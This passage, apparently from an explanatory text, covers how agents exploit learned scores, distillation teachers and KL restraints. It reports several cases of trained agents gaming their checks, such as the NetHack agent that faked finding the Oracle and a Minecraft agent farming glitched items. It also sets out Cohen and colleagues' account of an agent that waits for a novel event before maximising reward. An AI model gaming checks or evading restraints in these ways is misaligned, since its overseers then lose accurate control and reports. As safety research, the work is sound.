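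The skill-ratio score has the opposite fault, since it favours exaggeration and rare actions. In the earlier three-move example, strong players average 0.28 per move because they sometimes choose B and C. An agent that always plays A averages 0.69, and one that always plays the rare fourth move, D, averages 2.30. Even with perfect probabilities, an agent would therefore score higher by exaggerating strong play than by matching it, and errors in the small probabilities add to the gain.

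The ratio also has no upper limit, because the low-skill probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a similar ratio gave very large negative scores to tokens that the teacher assigned almost no probability. The most negative 1% of tokens accounted for nearly half of the total adjustment to the student. Yu and colleagues replaced such a score, a, with 2(e^(a/2) − 1), which is close to a for small values and never falls below −2. They also trained the student directly on the tokens that the teacher rated most probable. With both changes, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 6.9% to about 20%, and the average answer shrank from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

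The mirror image of their formula, 2(1 − e^(−a/2)), would keep skill-ratio scores below 2. Move D's score would fall from 2.30 to 1.37 and move A's from 0.69 to 0.59. This would stop a few rare moves from dominating training, but the agent would still prefer D. Changing the order would require one of the earlier fixes for rare moves, such as the cut-off.

### What trained agents have exploited

Dharna and colleagues describe two cases in which optimisation exploited a learned score. In one, researchers built an automatic search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, and used a classifier to judge the responses. The search found prompts so unusual that the classifier labelled safe responses as unsafe, and these useless prompts filled its collection. A judge that compared responses was harder to exploit. In the other case, a team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model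 too hard against a learned score for positive sentiment. The model then steered every story towards a wedding party. Paul Christiano, who led the team, suspected that a weak predictor of sentiment is more confident that weddings are positive than that other happy events are.

A learned reward can also expose flaws in another part of the system. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) showed Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game NetHack, such as "The door opens", and asked which was the better sign of progress. They trained a network to learn a reward from those choices, much as T-REX learns one from ranked demonstrations. An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself.

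Klissarov and colleagues then added the learned reward to the written reward for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down. The agent succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make other monsters appear in random shapes. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that checks for success counted this as finding the Oracle.

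The agent exploited the hand-written check, not the learned reward. The learned reward contributed by making the agent good enough at surviving to discover the trick. An agent trained on the hand-written reward alone did not find it. Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, because each reward on its own led to reasonable behaviour. The outcome also depended on the wording of the instructions to Llama 2. After they reworded these without changing the meaning much, the agent went down the dungeon as intended.

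An agent can also learn such tricks after being trained to imitate people. Dharna and colleagues report on a Minecraft agent that was first trained to imitate human players and then rewarded for obtaining items. A glitch makes items appear in the inventory without being crafted, and the agent collected rewards for these useless items. A version that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games did not do this, perhaps because it had more firmly learned the proper way to craft things.

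### Copying a flawed teacher too closely

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, looked for a similar failure in imitation itself. A teacher model only approximates good text, so a student could come closer to the teacher while moving away from good text. Normally nobody can measure the second distance. Tiapkin and colleagues made it measurable by using a third model, the *oracle*, whose output counted as good text by definition. Their main experiment had three steps:

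1. The oracle, with 3 billion parameters, answered 25,000 summarisation prompts. A teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million both trained on these answers.
2. The teacher answered 200,000 prompts, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. It went through the same answers 50 times.
3. On separate prompts, the researchers measured how far the student's predictions were from the teacher's and from the oracle's.

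The student's distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Tiapkin and colleagues call this *teacher hacking*. It differs from ordinary overfitting because the student kept getting closer to the teacher even on prompts it had not seen in training.

Less varied data made the problem worse. The researchers kept the total number of answers fixed but used only half or a fifth as many prompts, with more answers to each. The distance from the oracle got worse, but the distance from the teacher changed almost exactly as before, so someone who could see only the teacher distance would not have noticed the problem.

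Generating new answers throughout training prevented teacher hacking, whether the teacher or the student wrote them. Limiting training to one to three passes through fixed data also avoided it, and using two or three answers per prompt instead of one reduced it. With new answers, the distance from the teacher fell along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Teacher hacking coincided with a departure from that line, a warning sign that doesn't require an oracle.

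These models were small, and the student copied the teacher's probabilities instead of searching for a high score, so the experiment gives little evidence of how severe the damage would be in reinforcement learning. New data also does not always fix the problem. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the students fell into loops while training on answers they had just written. Those answers were long, and the training scored only the tokens the student chose, which may explain the different result.

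### Retraining the judge

If an agent exploits the errors of a fixed judge, a natural remedy is to keep correcting the judge, as adversarial imitation does. It alternates between training the agent on the discriminator's score and retraining the discriminator to tell the experts' behaviour from the agent's latest behaviour. An ideal discriminator's log-odds are the skill-ratio score with the agent in place of the low-skill players. Suppose the agent plays an overrated move half the time, while experts play it one time in 1,000. After retraining, the move scores ln(0.001 / 0.5), or about −6.2, so the agent soon stops benefiting from the error.

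The correction comes only after the agent has made the mistake, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a public road. The agent may then move on to the next overrated action, so the process can take many rounds. Once the agent behaves exactly like the experts, every action scores zero, and the score provides no signal for further improvement. BeTAIL's drivers, trained this way, remained slower than the people they imitated.

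Adversarial imitation also loses the scale of skill, because its discriminator only distinguishes experts from the agent. A developer could keep the scale by adding the agent's games to the training data of a skill-conditioned model, labeled with the rating the agent earned in them. If the agent wins few games with its strange moves, the model will learn to associate those moves with weak play. But this approach brings back the hand-written rule for who won, and it needs an environment where the agent can play rated games.

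### The model as a restraint

Developers can also reverse the roles, using a written reward to set the goal and the imitation model only to limit how the agent achieves it. The agent then maximises R − λ·D_KL(π ‖ p), where R is the written reward, π is the agent's policy and p is the imitation model's prediction of human behaviour. Allie's search uses the same penalty for departing from p. For a single decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to p(a)·exp(R(a)/λ).

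Suppose a winning action earns 1, everything else earns 0, and λ is 0.1. If people choose the winning action 10% of the time, the agent will choose it more than 99.9% of the time. If they choose it once in a million times, the agent will choose it only about 2% of the time. The restraint therefore lets the agent favor the better actions among those people take, while heavily penalizing actions they almost never take. An error in p no longer earns the agent anything by itself, but it can make the penalty for a bad action too small.

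*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to no-press Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players must both cooperate and compete but cannot send one another messages. An agent that learns only by playing against copies of itself may develop habits that human partners don't share. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained their agent, Diplodocus, through self-play with a penalty for straying from a policy that imitates people. The same process produced a model of human play and an agent that responds well to it.

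Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating. This is strong evidence that a model of human behaviour can improve an agent that has a written reward. But it doesn't test whether the restraint can stop an agent from exploiting a bad reward, because this agent was rewarded for winning, which is what its developers wanted.

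### Why the restraint may fail

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a penalty can't be relied on to restrain a very capable agent. The developer wants the agent to stay close to trusted people but can only keep it close to a model of them. Suppose those people never take a certain harmful action and the model gives it a probability of 0.5%, so its prediction is nearly perfect. An agent that matches the model exactly will take the action 0.5% of the time. Its divergence from the model is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do.

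The main argument concerns situations that have never occurred before. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every explanation of human behaviour that a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. One explanation might be that people always act with care. Another might be that they act with care until a specific new event happens, then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Both fit the existing records equally well because the event has never happened.

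The second program is longer because it has to describe the event, the reward and a way of searching for good actions. If that takes 20 extra bits, the imitator still gives the second explanation about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the weight of the first. An agent that waits for the event and then switches to maximising its reward incurs a total penalty of about ln(2²⁰), or 14 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural). This total doesn't grow, however long the agent goes on acting. Over 1,000 further steps, it averages only 0.014 nats per step, which would look like very close imitation.

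More data helps little. As the data covers more events, the simplest event that has never happened takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows extremely slowly. Replacing the divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because the only actions that would become more probable are those that maximise the reward, even if the model of people is perfect.

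The danger depends on several assumptions:

- The written reward is flawed, so that behaviour with nearly the highest possible reward is harmful. In chess, where the highest reward just means winning, an agent that escaped the restraint would merely play less like a person.
- The agent is capable enough to find such behaviour and to recognise a suitable new event.
- The developer allows a total divergence large enough to pay for the switch.
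- The imitator resembles the ideal one, which no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues reply that the ideal represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem there should worry people who build increasingly careful systems.

They looked for the same effect in an existing language model, Mixtral. In a simulated conversation, the agent wrote a teacher's lines and ordinary Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent's reward was a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply was. Instead of the usual penalty for diverging from Mixtral, the agent had a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats of divergence over a 256-token conversation.

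With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many such replies fit into one conversation. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the ordinary model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases, and over the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

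Roughly speaking, a budget of 10 nats lets the agent adopt behaviour that Mixtral would show in one conversation out of 22,000 (e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would keep silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you". So the agent probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's version of it, although nobody directly measured how often human teachers keep silent.

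The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that an agent can easily push an imitation model into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't show an agent waiting for a new event, and the silence was simple for reasons unrelated to the reward, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. They did only seven training runs and discarded one with the smaller budget because its agent had learned too little. The reward was also much of the problem, because it gave half a point for an empty reply.

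Their proposed alternative is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%, and no agent with a finite budget can take it. These lowest probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator hands the decision to a person. If the true explanation is in the set, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people it imitates.

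Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. It would need people available to respond to its requests, although the researchers expect these to become rarer over time. It would also rule out some good but unusual actions, which limits how far the agent can surpass its demonstrators.

### How much pressure each use puts on the model

Letting a model act directly exploits its errors the least, because nothing searches for them. If the model assigns a 1% probability to a blunder that people play 0.1% of the time, it blunders once in 100 moves instead of once in 1,000. Those extra blunders can still ruin a long run, but they stay in proportion to the model's estimate. Always choosing the most probable move exploits errors somewhat more, but only among moves to which the model already assigns a high probability.

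A judge's score is under little optimization pressure when it rates ordinary human games. When the judge picks the best of several candidate actions, however, it tends to favor the ones it overrates. If all the candidates are equally good and the judge's errors are normally distributed, it overrates the winner by an average of about 1.8 standard deviations of the error with 16 candidates, and about 3.2 with 1,000.

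Optimisation pressure is greatest when the score is used as a training signal, because an agent may try millions of actions. In the same calculation, the score overrates the best-scoring of a million candidates by almost five standard deviations. The agent can also steer towards situations where the model's errors are larger, so the accuracy measured on human records applies to less and less of what the agent does as training continues.
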